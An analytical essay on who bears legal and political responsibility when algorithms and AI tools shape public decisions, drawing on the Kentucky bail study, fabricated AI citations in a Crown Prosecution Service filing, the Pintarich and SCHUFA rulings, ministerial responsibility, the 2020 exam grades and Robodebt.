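AI can also shield officials from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges decide whether an arrested person must put up money to leave jail before trial. Pretrial officers could already tell judges whether an algorithm rated the person a low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from anyone rated low or moderate. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

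This let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Albright used records of about 131,000 cases to compare people just below the cut-off for high risk with people just above it, before and after the law. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing, so Albright adjusted for that. The recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

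Albright argues that a recommendation can change judges' decisions, even if it tells them almost nothing new, because it changes the consequences they face for a mistake. Judges have a reason to be harsh, since they may face a public outcry if someone they release commits a crime, but nobody will ever find out if someone they jail would have behaved well. Once the state recommends release, a judge who follows the advice can share the blame with whoever wrote it.

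The study does not measure blame directly, and judges may instead have felt they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, or simply accepted the default. Laziness is a less convincing explanation, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words over the phone, such as "flight risk". In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright concludes more broadly that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions".

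If Albright is right, officials who depart from a recommendation may face more blame than if there had been no recommendation. Albright mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail did not match the risk assessment. An ambitious or nervous official could easily learn from such cases that it is safer to follow the recommendation.

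The system protected the Kentucky judges, while the Detroit detective suffered for relying on it. The difference may be whether anyone more powerful backed the recommendation, which would explain why the Kentucky case appears to contradict Elish. Kentucky's legislature had publicly told judges what to do, whereas Detroit's police chief treated the match as a lead that officers should have investigated properly. According to Green, Austria's employment service praises its algorithm as objective and precise, but calls it merely a "second opinion" when people criticise it. Staff who follow advice like that cannot be sure whether their employer will defend them.

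### The prosecutors and the cases that did not exist

A recent English case tests how far the idea of a moral crumple zone should go. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, was acting for the Romanian courts against two people appealing their extradition to Romania. In June 2025 the CPS filed a document that relied partly on two judgments that do not exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. The High Court judge, Sweeting (2026), recounted the events in a postscript to his ruling in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*.

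Several people missed the mistake. A junior barrister for the prosecution repeated the citations in a second document nine days later, and nobody noticed the mistake when the court considered whether to allow the appeals. By February 2026 the prosecution no longer relied on the two cases in its written argument, but it did not tell the court why. The appellants' lawyers, who had searched the usual databases for the cases and not found them, then raised the matter with the CPS.

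The CPS apologised and said that the citations had probably come from AI, but that the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not checked the document properly. Managers looked at 78 of the lawyer's other cases and found no similar problems. The CPS reviewed its internal processes and reminded extradition lawyers of their duty to the court. It later had to apologise again for wrongly telling the judge that the appellants' side had found the error first. The junior barrister had spotted it independently and told the CPS shortly before. Sweeting accepted the apologies and dismissed the appeals, which the false citations had not affected.

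There is a good case for holding the lawyer responsible. Lawyers had a duty to check their sources long before AI existed, and anyone with access to a legal database could easily have discovered that the cases were missing. The lawyer also had the training to check the citations and the authority to delete them. The Three Mile Island operators had no such easy check, because their instruments were misleading. Accepting AI as an excuse would also set a bad precedent, since prosecutors ask courts to take away people's liberty and their documents need to be reliable.

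"Human error" explains very little, which is a reason to examine decisions made higher up. Sweeting's account leaves out who made the tool available, whether the lawyer had been trained to use it, how many cases the lawyer was handling and whether anyone else was supposed to verify citations. If the CPS expected AI to speed up its lawyers' work, it should have expected them to spend less time on each document. Two later chances to catch the error were also missed, which suggests that each reader trusted the one before, a problem that a reminder to be careful does not fix.

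The first reading is more persuasive for this mistake, because the lawyer had a simple and reliable test and did not use it. The CPS also took some of the blame by apologising publicly and having a Chief Crown Prosecutor write to the court, and the postscript does not name the lawyer. But the argument would be much weaker if the AI had produced a risk score, or a subtly slanted summary of a thousand pages of evidence. It is fair to criticise someone for not checking only if they had time to check and could have recognised a wrong answer.

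### What makes review real

First, officials need enough time to check each file, and departments should measure how much that is. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research which found that time pressure and complex tasks may increase overreliance on automated advice. A manager could give experienced staff a few dozen files with no deadline and record how long they take to find the errors. If they need 20 minutes per file, a department that sets a five-minute target is accepting that officials will miss some errors.

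Reviewers also need evidence that does not come from the system they are checking, such as bank statements in Reed's case. Green suggests that it can help if people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. If the caseworker had first read Reed's file and provisionally approved the claim, the recommendation to refuse it would have surprised her and given her a reason to investigate. This takes about as long as deciding the claim without AI, so a department might do it only for refusals or for a random sample of claims.

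Giving officials the authority to disagree with AI output achieves little if using it is unpleasant. In Allegheny County, staff had to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. That may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. A department could reduce this imbalance by asking for a sentence of explanation in both cases, or by having supervisors examine a sample of agreements as closely as they examine overrides. It should also avoid setting a target for how often staff disagree, because a high override rate might mean that reviewers are alert, that the system is bad or that staff are making decisions worse.

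Reviewers can still be held accountable without being penalized for disagreeing with the system. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* also cites evidence that people show less automation bias when they expect to explain their decisions to others. What they have to explain matters. Requiring a reviewer to describe which documents she read gives her a reason to read them. If she instead expects punishment whenever an override turns out badly, she has a reason to agree with the system, or to work around it quietly, as the Polish clerks did.

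Finally, a department can test its reviewers by slipping files with known errors into their work and counting how many errors they catch and how many correct results they overturn. Green would go further and require agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the earlier example, testing with known errors would have shown senior officials that their reviewer was likely to miss about 30 errors in every 1,000 claims. If they had gone ahead anyway, it would have been much harder for them to blame the reviewer for those errors.

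## Whose decision it is in law when a machine produces it

When someone challenges a public decision, the court has to know whose decision it is examining. If a law allows "the minister" to refuse a benefit, a refusal by anyone who lacks that power may have no legal effect, even if it is sensible. Legislative committees also need to know whose decision it was so that they can call the right person to give evidence.

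The legal author need not be to blame. In Ana Reed's case, it could be a minister who has never heard of her.

### Delegates and stand-ins

When a legislature gives a power to a particular person, that person must normally exercise it themselves. Lawyers call this the *rule against delegation*. Laws can make exceptions, and many let a minister delegate a power in writing. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022), a briefing for government lawyers, explains that such a delegate acts in their own name and uses their own judgement. The minister cannot tell the delegate what to decide unless the law provides for it.

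Formal delegation can't cover everything a department does. In 1943 a company called Carltona challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because an official, rather than the minister, had made the decision. The English Court of Appeal ruled against the company because ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", and because the minister would answer to parliament for what the official did. Under the resulting *Carltona principle*, an official's decision within a department counts as the minister's own, unless the law requires the minister to decide personally (Daly 2020, *Escape from Carltona?*).

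The refusal is legally the decision of Reed's caseworker if the caseworker is a delegate, and the minister's if the caseworker acts under the Carltona principle.

The principle has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s, because a junior minister had authorised the detention and the law required the Secretary of State to decide personally. Daly notes that the court relied mainly on the wording of the law. It also considered how serious indefinite detention is, and saw no sign that deciding personally would have overburdened the Secretary of State.

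Australia's Migration Act still reserves several visa powers for "the Minister personally" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026, June version). Software could break a rule like this without making any final decision. In the 1996 case *Ozmanian*, an official followed guidelines to conclude that a man's visa request did not need the minister's attention, and an adviser signed the rejection letter. The judge held that even the choice not to consider a request belonged to the minister. An appeal court overturned the result for reasons unrelated to the Carltona principle, and the Australian Government Solicitor regards the judge's reasoning on that principle as still valid. A tool that sorted the minister's post and sent most requests straight to rejection would raise the same objection.

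### Whether a machine can stand in for a minister

One of the two reasons for the Carltona principle, that a department with millions of cases has a practical need for help, applies well to computers. The other, that ministers answer to parliament for their officials, is harder to apply. A minister can ask an official what they considered, instruct them to act differently and discipline them if they don't, and can then give parliament an informed answer. A program cannot take part in that kind of relationship. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court judge, warns in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that it "cannot be assumed" that the principle extends to an automated system. The UK also has no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2025), so a department that automates decisions without clear authority from parliament takes a legal risk.

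Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, argues that courts should apply the Carltona principle to machine learning because the principle has limits. A court would ask how serious the decision is, whether the system is good enough to make it, and whether the minister keeps real oversight. In *Bourgass* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court held that prison staff could not keep inmates in long-term segregation on the minister's behalf, because the link between the prison and the ministry was too weak. A court could rule against the use of a system run by a private supplier for a similar reason. The advantage of this approach is that judges can decide whether the minister was entitled to hand over the decision without understanding how the software reached its answer.

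The American scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr doubt that courts would treat the use of an algorithm as delegation, because an algorithm has no interests of its own, officials set its goal, and governments have always used measuring instruments. Casale replies that machine-learning systems draw connections nobody asked for and keep changing as they take in new data. The point about change, like Matthias's, does not apply to systems that stop learning before an agency uses them. The point about unexpected connections is stronger, because officials do not choose the grounds a system will use just by setting its goal.

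A more useful question may be what the law requires somebody to judge. Casale cites English cases in which an authority's duty depended on a preliminary question that the authority had to answer itself. For instance, a council that must house any "child in need" must itself decide whether a child is in need. If software answers a question like that, an official's signature on the final decision may not make it lawful. In Reed's case, a calculator can add up her bank balances because that is measurement, but deciding whether she gave money away to qualify for benefit takes judgement. A caseworker who uses a score to settle that question has handed over part of the decision.

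### Laws that let a computer decide

Some legislatures have dealt with the problem directly. Under section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, an officer may make the Secretary of State's decisions, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section was still in force in August 2026, and Parliament has extended it several times to cover newer benefits, including Universal Credit. It does not distinguish between simple and difficult decisions or specify a kind of computer. The Department for Work and Pensions says staff will make the decisions in its Universal Credit trial, but section 2 does not require this.

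Australia used a *deeming clause*, which requires courts to treat something as having happened whether or not it did. Parliament inserted section 495A into the Migration Act in 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. The section lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treats the minister as having made them. The programs must operate "under the Minister's control", the immigration department told a senator in an answer recorded in the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012). The section covers only designated parts of migration law, but the minister can add to them. Migration Alliance's *Migration (Designated Migration Law - Visa Condition 8208) Determination* (2024) reports that the government used this power in 2024 for decisions about a single visa condition.

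Provisions of this kind spread quickly in Australia. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) cites a journalist's 2017 count of 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that allowed computers to make decisions for the responsible officer. According to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*, a parliamentary committee asked Clare O'Neil, then home affairs minister, to assure it that a new tool would not completely automate discretionary decisions. The committee was concerned that a program would apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should decide on their merits.

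Germany's general Administrative Procedure Act has included a limit of this kind since 2017. Section 35a allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Tax and social security have their own rules. Under a law like section 35a, a computer could refuse a claim because the applicant's savings exceed a fixed limit, but it could not decide whether to waive the limit in a case of hardship. But many decisions involve both fixed rules and discretion, so a department would have to separate the hardship question and give it to a person.

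### The tax letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* shows what can happen when no such law applies. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer spoke to both men, then typed some details into a template, and a computer produced and sent a letter. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, by the end of January. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time.

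The officer had not read the letter. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest, and he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive such a large sum. The tax office later said it had sent the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to waive only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not use it again.

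In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the tax office's letter, read naturally, meant that A$839,000 would settle Pintarich's whole debt. He still lost, by two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Nobody at the tax office had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision, whatever the letter said. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such a situation "unlikely to arise very often".

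Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the court should ask whether an authorised officer, doing his ordinary work, had done something that anyone would take for a decision. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates and then signs without checking, although it came back with a mistake in it. He thought an agency should not be able to disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer privately had in mind. Kerr also observed that departments were already using automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and wrote that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static".

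The majority's test is awkward for departments as well as for the public. If Reed received a refusal that no official had considered, she could argue that the department had not yet decided her claim. That might force it to look at her file, but she would be without money in the meantime. People who received a favourable letter could not safely rely on it. The majority's prediction looks optimistic now that a language model can add a promise that no official typed to a letter, which a busy officer may then send unread.

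Kerr's approach places the risk on the agency, which chose the software and could have read the letter. This seems fairer, though it could bind a department to a promise that a language model generated in error. That danger is limited because, as Kerr noted, an agency can sometimes treat a decision as legally invalid if it involved a serious mistake, which the tax office had chosen not to argue. A court would then examine the mistake openly instead of finding that there had been no decision.

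The ruling has limits. The majority described its test as a general statement that might not suit every issue, and it was considering a badly chosen template, not a system designed to decide cases. Casale notes that UK law has no equivalent requirement. But Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins describes a later Senate hearing at which Senator Eric Abetz asked how the tax office would assure people that they could rely on its letters, and a senior official promised changes.

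### The credit score that was a decision

The EU's Court of Justice took the opposite approach in a case about a refused loan. A German bank had turned down an applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a private company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

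EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a poor SCHUFA credit score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

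The court was trying to close a legal gap. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that if the bank alone had counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally lacked the information. The ruling therefore puts legal duties on the organisation that knows how the score works.

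The case was about a private lender, but the same law covers most public bodies, which often act on scores calculated by a supplier or another agency. Suppose Reed lived in an EU country and a separate agency produced her score of 84. If caseworkers refused 98 of every 100 claims that scored above 80, the score would probably count as a decision, and that agency would owe her an explanation. If they refused 60, her argument for one would be much weaker. The court did not say how closely staff must follow a score for it to count as a decision, so the answer could depend on whether the department records how often they depart from it.

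The refusal would still be the department's decision in law. The ruling determines who has duties under data protection law, but it does not give a scoring company the legal power to grant or refuse benefits. Reed could therefore have one claim against the agency for an explanation and another against the department for an unlawful refusal. Having two claims may be inconvenient for her, but it reflects the fact that both bodies contributed to the refusal.

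### An author who may know nothing

A deeming clause avoids the result in *Pintarich*, because somebody has always made the decision in law. Suppose such a clause applied to the system that stopped Daniel Osei's housing benefit before any official had looked at his case. Osei would know whose decision to challenge, a court could cancel it, and a parliamentary committee could call the minister. These advantages matter most to someone who has already been passed from one office to another.

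But the clause doesn't help the minister find out why the payments stopped. It also weakens one of Osei's best arguments, that nobody with the power to stop his benefit ever decided to do so. Under the clause, the law treats the minister as having made that decision, even if the minister was unaware of it when the system acted.

Defenders of these clauses can fairly reply that the Carltona principle is also a fiction, since ministers know nothing about most of the decisions officials make for them. But under the Carltona principle, an official has considered the case and can tell the minister about it. A deeming clause can leave the minister with the same duty to answer but no official to ask about the case.

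The control requirement in section 495A might help if courts took it seriously. A claimant could argue that a program is not "under the Minister's control" if only the supplier can inspect or change it. Other laws separate control of the program from legal authorship of the decision. Under Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, the minister can arrange for programs to take administrative action that is the minister's to take, but the programs run "under the Secretary's control" (the Secretary is the department's most senior official). The UK's section 2 requires only that an officer be responsible for the computer's "operation". That officer might be a technical manager who keeps the system running but has no say over its rules. If a committee held that manager responsible for bad decisions, the law would have created a moral crumple zone.

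A legislature could avoid this by making the clause apply only if the department names an overseer of the kind that Osei's department needed, with real access to the system and the power to suspend it. Without such an official, the department would have to go back to having people make the decisions.

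## Whether ministers can still answer for their departments

Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, ministers answer to parliament for everything their departments do, regardless of who legally made the decision. The convention assumes that when something goes wrong, somebody in the department can tell the minister what happened and why. It has never required ministers to understand every task their staff carry out.

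### Informing, explaining, correcting and resigning

In the UK, both Houses of Parliament passed resolutions on the subject in 1997. According to the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants*, published in 2012, these turned an unwritten convention into a clear rule that only Parliament can change. The prime minister's *Ministerial Code*, in its October 2025 version, contains the same duties:

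- *Inform.* Ministers must give Parliament accurate and truthful information, and may withhold it only when disclosure would be against the public interest.
- *Explain.* They must account for the policies, decisions and actions of their departments and agencies.
- *Correct.* If they have misinformed Parliament by accident, they must put it right at the earliest opportunity.
- *Resign.* A minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign.

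A minister's duty to resign applies to deliberate deception, not to a department's mistakes. A minister who unknowingly repeats a false statistic that a language model added to a briefing only has to correct it. Parliament also has little power to remove a minister, because the prime minister decides who stays. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, notes that a vote of no confidence in a minister has no formal effect, even if it does political damage. Political pressure can still lead ministers to resign when the rules don't require it. Amber Rudd resigned as home secretary in 2018 after giving a parliamentary committee wrong information about targets for removing illegal immigrants, although she said she had done so inadvertently.

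Sir Thomas Dugdale's resignation as agriculture minister in 1954 is the classic example of a minister taking responsibility for officials' mistakes. An inquiry had examined how his ministry disposed of land at Crichel Down that the Air Ministry no longer needed. Dugdale told the House of Commons that he must "accept full responsibility to Parliament for any mistakes and inefficiency of officials". But the Constitution Committee points out that he had taken part in the land dealings himself and seemed to have lost the support of his own party's MPs.

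In the same debate the home secretary, Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, distinguished four situations:

1. An official carried out the minister's explicit order. The minister must protect the official.
2. An official acted properly under the minister's policy. The minister must protect and defend the official.
3. An official made a mistake or caused a delay, but not on an important question of policy and without seriously affecting anyone's rights. The minister accepts responsibility, promises to fix the problem and does not criticise the official in public.
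4. An official did something reprehensible that the minister disapproves of and knew nothing about. The minister need not defend it but must still tell Parliament what went wrong.

The decision to refuse Ana Reed's benefit does not fit any of these categories well. If the minister approved the scoring tool and the caseworker used it as instructed, the minister should defend the caseworker. But the caseworker also failed to notice that a savings account was invented. Reed lost her benefit because of that mistake, so it is too serious to count as a minor slip, but it is hardly reprehensible. Maxwell Fyfe sorted cases by what the official had done, which is less helpful when much of the error came from a tool that the department told the official to use.

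### Where policy ends and operations begin

Some ministers have tried to limit the convention. Michael Howard, home secretary from 1993 to 1997, dismissed the head of the Prison Service, Derek Lewis, after a series of escapes that he regarded as operational failures. Howard later told the Constitution Committee that ministers are accountable for everything in their department's remit but not responsible for all of it. On this view, they must answer questions about a failure, but the blame belongs to whoever made the decision.

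Howard's distinction has some merit, because nobody can supervise a department as large as the modern Home Office. The MP Margaret Hodge told the committee that the department had 28 civil servants when the convention took shape, and 34,000 even after losing work to the Ministry of Justice. The committee nevertheless rejected the distinction, mainly for practical reasons. If ministers could reply that somebody else had taken a decision, Parliament would learn nothing, and ministers would be tempted to disown failures while taking credit for successes. Witnesses also disagreed about whether anyone could clearly separate making policy from implementing it, since ministers often get involved in both.

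Scoring tools make it harder to separate policy from operational matters. Suppose a tool recommends refusing housing benefit claims that score above a cut-off, and that 5,000 of this year's claims score above 80 and 12,000 score above 70. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 sounds operational because a manager changes only one software setting, but the tool will then recommend refusing another 7,000 people. Few changes to the regulations would affect as many. If the minister could call the cut-off an operational matter, Parliament could not get a proper answer about one of the most important choices in the system.

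Presidential systems do not rely on the convention of ministerial responsibility. In the United States, department heads are not members of Congress. The president nominates them, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss them. Congress can summon them to hearings, demand documents, cut their budgets and, in extreme cases, impeach them, but it cannot vote them out merely because it has lost confidence in their work. Appointees who run an agency often have to defend it in person, whereas British civil servants give evidence to committees on behalf of their minister and under the minister's direction. It is therefore easier to question an American agency head about a bad scoring tool they bought, but easier to hold a British minister responsible for the whole department.

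### How a submission reaches the minister

Ministers make most policy decisions on the basis of a *submission*, a short paper in which officials set out the options and recommend one. Suppose officials are advising on whether to raise the savings limit for housing benefit. AI can now contribute at most stages:

1. **Evidence.** Officials collect research and consult the public. A government tool called Consult can group and summarise the responses.
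2. **Options.** A language model summarises the research and suggests ways to achieve the minister's aim.
3. **First draft.** An official asks a model to write the submission, then edits it.
4. **Clearance.** Senior officials read the draft, question its author and ask for changes.
5. **Decision.** The minister reads the submission, perhaps with the help of another AI summary, and decides.
6. **Parliament.** Officials brief the minister for debates and questions. A tool called Parlex helps them plan how to take a bill through Parliament.

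The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* discusses several of these tools. When it came out in 2025, more than 1,000 people in two departments were using Redbox, a tool that could summarise submissions and other policy documents. At a civil service event in 2024, officials had shown Redbox analysing a paper on problems with the electricity grid and summarising a regulator's ideas for solving them.

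The government encourages this kind of use. In May 2025 it launched the AI Knowledge Hub, a collection of guidance and ready-made prompts for civil servants. The technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament in *Ministers* (2026), a written answer, that the hub includes guidance on prompts for draft ministerial submissions. Officials must read the draft for accuracy and relevance and check that all its sources are verified. Murray had earlier said in *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) that the department's policy teams can use approved AI tools to draft documents and analyse data, but that a human remains responsible for every policy document, analysis and decision. Baroness Lloyd reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that over 221,000 civil servants had taken part in AI training that covered drafting advice and correspondence.

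The ministers' answers do not quite agree on which guidance applies. Lloyd told Parliament in March 2026 that the hub had superseded an earlier guide, the AI Playbook, but about five weeks later Murray said the culture department's approach followed the Playbook. More importantly, neither minister gave figures for how often officials' checks find a mistake.

The instruction to check sources is sensible and might have prevented the false citations that embarrassed the Crown Prosecution Service, but it covers only what is in the draft. Every sentence in a submission can be true even if the submission omits the option the minister would have chosen.

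### Advice that nobody worked out

A minister can normally test advice by questioning the person who wrote it. The Institute for Government explains that senior officials and ministers ask policy makers how they reached their conclusions, partly to check the quality of the work and partly to expose the trade-offs. Suppose the minister asks why the submission on savings does not propose a higher limit for disabled claimants. An official who spent three weeks on the problem might answer that she considered it, but it would cost £40 million and local offices could not check eligibility. If she had instead edited a model's draft, she could confirm the figures in it but might never have thought about disabled claimants. Asking the model why it left them out would not help much, since its explanation might not be the real reason.

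The Institute for Government is less worried about this, and compares checking a model's work to checking another official's. People also make mistakes and have biases, and senior officials have always signed papers that juniors drafted. The comparison is fair on accuracy, but a senior official can bring the junior to the meeting, and the junior will remember the arguments left out of the paper.

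Officials usually discard several ideas before they recommend one, and a later minister or inquiry may want to know which ideas and why. AI could improve the written record of these decisions, because a model can list 20 options in a minute and the department can save the list with the prompt that produced it. However, the list is of little use unless an official writes down why 19 of the options were wrong. Otherwise, a reader may assume that officials considered and rejected an option that nobody read.

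AI may also make it harder for officials to disagree with their ministers. The UK's *Ministerial Code* tells ministers to "demand and welcome candid advice". The most senior official in a department can also ask the minister for a written direction to proceed if a spending plan seems improper or poor value for money, which records that the minister insisted. Officials will only do this if they have doubts, and people often discover their doubts while trying to write the case for something. A former member of the government's Office for AI, who tried using ChatGPT to write a submission for Civil Service World, found that the skill shifted from writing towards reading and improving. Someone who asks a model for a paper in favour of a higher savings limit will usually get a competent one, and can improve it without considering the case against a higher limit.

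In return, ministers may be able to ask officials better questions, for instance after using a language model to read up on savings rules. The Institute for Government worries that such ministers could instead become attached to superficial talking points. That is possible, but ministers could also pick these up from newspaper columns. The effect on junior officials is a more serious worry. They learn a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, which AI now does. If they stop learning this way, departments may eventually run short of people who can evaluate the advice at all.

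### The 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, instead calculated most A-level grades with a statistical model that combined each school's past results with its teachers' ranking of their pupils. Nearly 40% of the grades were lower than teachers had proposed. A strong pupil at a school with poor past results could lose a university place because of how earlier pupils had done. After four days of protests, the government abandoned the model and gave pupils their teachers' grades where these were higher.

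Within a fortnight of the results, the head of Ofqual had resigned and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had decided to replace the most senior official at the Department for Education. Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm". The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed in office for another year.

An unnamed participant in the discussion recorded in the Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence Seminar* (2024) objected to this account. The participant argued that the algorithm had "worked fine", and that decision-makers knew what it would do, chose to use it, and then "offloaded" accountability for the results onto it. The published note gives no evidence for this, and "worked fine" is a generous description of a model that treated some pupils so badly. But the main point is convincing. In March 2020 Williamson had told Ofqual to keep the overall distribution of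 grades similar to previous years. Teachers proposed much higher grades than usual, so any method that followed his instruction would have had to lower a great many of them.

Williamson's defenders could say that the model's design was Ofqual's responsibility, because Ofqual is independent of the department and answers directly to Parliament. That argument is reasonable for the details of the formula but much weaker for its goal, which was a minister's policy. If officials were carrying out that policy properly, Maxwell Fyfe would have expected the minister to defend them.

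A minister could have understood the trade-off between keeping grades steady and being fair to individual pupils without seeing any code, so the trouble did not come from the technology being too complicated to understand.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used even simpler methods, and the consequences were much worse. From 2015 it divided people's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the average was higher, the government inferred that they had under-reported their earnings. People who could not prove otherwise received a demand for repayment.

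Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Their income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the system would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights.

A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted this passage in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's central question was how an unlawful scheme had got through Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the best account of the evidence. It quotes the Royal Commission's findings at length and disagrees with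 several of them.

In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister, authorised officials to develop the plan. The paper he signed indicated that averaging people's income in this way would require a change in the law. On 25 March, a Cabinet committee approved a final proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison should have asked why the legal advice had reversed, and that he had "failed to meet his ministerial responsibility" to make sure Cabinet was properly informed and the scheme was lawful.

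The Royal Commission also criticised other ministers. The Goulburn Post reported its view that Christian Porter, a later social services minister, should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it had. Alan Tudge, who was human services minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, according to a passage quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The Royal Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, the top official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had been knowingly involved in misleading the Cabinet committee. In 2017, it found, she had stopped her staff from obtaining legal advice so that the Ombudsman would not discover the scheme was unlawful.

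The Royal Commission referred Morrison, Campbell and four other officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision after its inspector found that the head of the commission had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior manager, had misled colleagues about whether the plan involved averaging and had deleted a reference to averaging from the draft proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official in the social services department, had misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

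Officials faced a separate disciplinary process. A Public Service Commission taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches.

Compensation for robodebt victims took longer. They received about A$112 million in 2022 from a class action that the government had settled the year before. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, they appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new information, and a court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share, so the average would be roughly A$3,800 each. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* gives the end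 of 2026 as the expected deadline for the first payments from this settlement, more than 11 years after Cabinet approved the scheme.

### Whether Morrison should have asked

The two commissions answered different questions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had to decide whether Morrison was dishonest, and it accepted that a minister can be responsible to Cabinet for a department's failings without being personally at fault. But it also defended in detail his decision not to ask about the law.

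Departments often disagree about a plan at first and settle their differences later, so a change of advice was not alarming in itself. Ministers treated the final proposal as a "warranty" from the top officials of both departments that it had identified all the issues. Morrison was not a lawyer, and the proposal was one of 51 from his portfolio. The Cabinet committee was meeting for four to six hours at a time in the weeks before the budget. Its members worked mostly from the finance department's summaries and usually paid little attention to the full proposals attached.

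The commissions disagree about what Morrison would have heard if he had asked. The Royal Commission thought Wilson would have told him that the other department had apparently changed its position on averaging, which would have been a useful clue because the savings depended on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought he would have heard that officials now better understood how the plan complied with the law, and that nobody could have blamed him for accepting this.

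The second account may well be right, and it is a good reason not to call Morrison corrupt, but it does little to excuse a minister for not asking questions. A minister needs no legal training to notice that one paper says the law must change and another says it need not. Even a false answer would have left a record of who gave it and when, and an official who had to explain the change might have realised that there was no good explanation.

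Morrison took the outcome as vindication. In a statement quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*, he said that ministers must be able to rely on their departments and that the advice had been wrong. Both claims are true, but the officials had also relied on one another. If everyone in the chain can point to someone else's assurance, Parliament may have to wait eight years for an inquiry to establish what happened.

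### What is left of the convention

One view is that AI changes very little. Ministers answer for their departments because of the office they hold, so they do not need to understand the tools their staff use, just as they do not need to understand the engineering of a bridge. The Constitution Committee praised this convention because it "leaves no gaps". Robodebt offers some support for this view. The ministers now arranging tax exemptions for the victims have to put the scheme right even though they are not to blame for it, since their party was in opposition when it ran.

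The opposing view is that ministers need knowledge to explain a decision and control to correct it, and that a minister who has neither can only apologise. Participants in the Committee on Standards in Public Life's seminar suggested that the government does not know all the ways it and its suppliers already use AI. Ministers cannot explain the effects of a tool they have not been told about. If a department depends on a supplier to change the software, the minister may also be unable to keep a promise to fix it.

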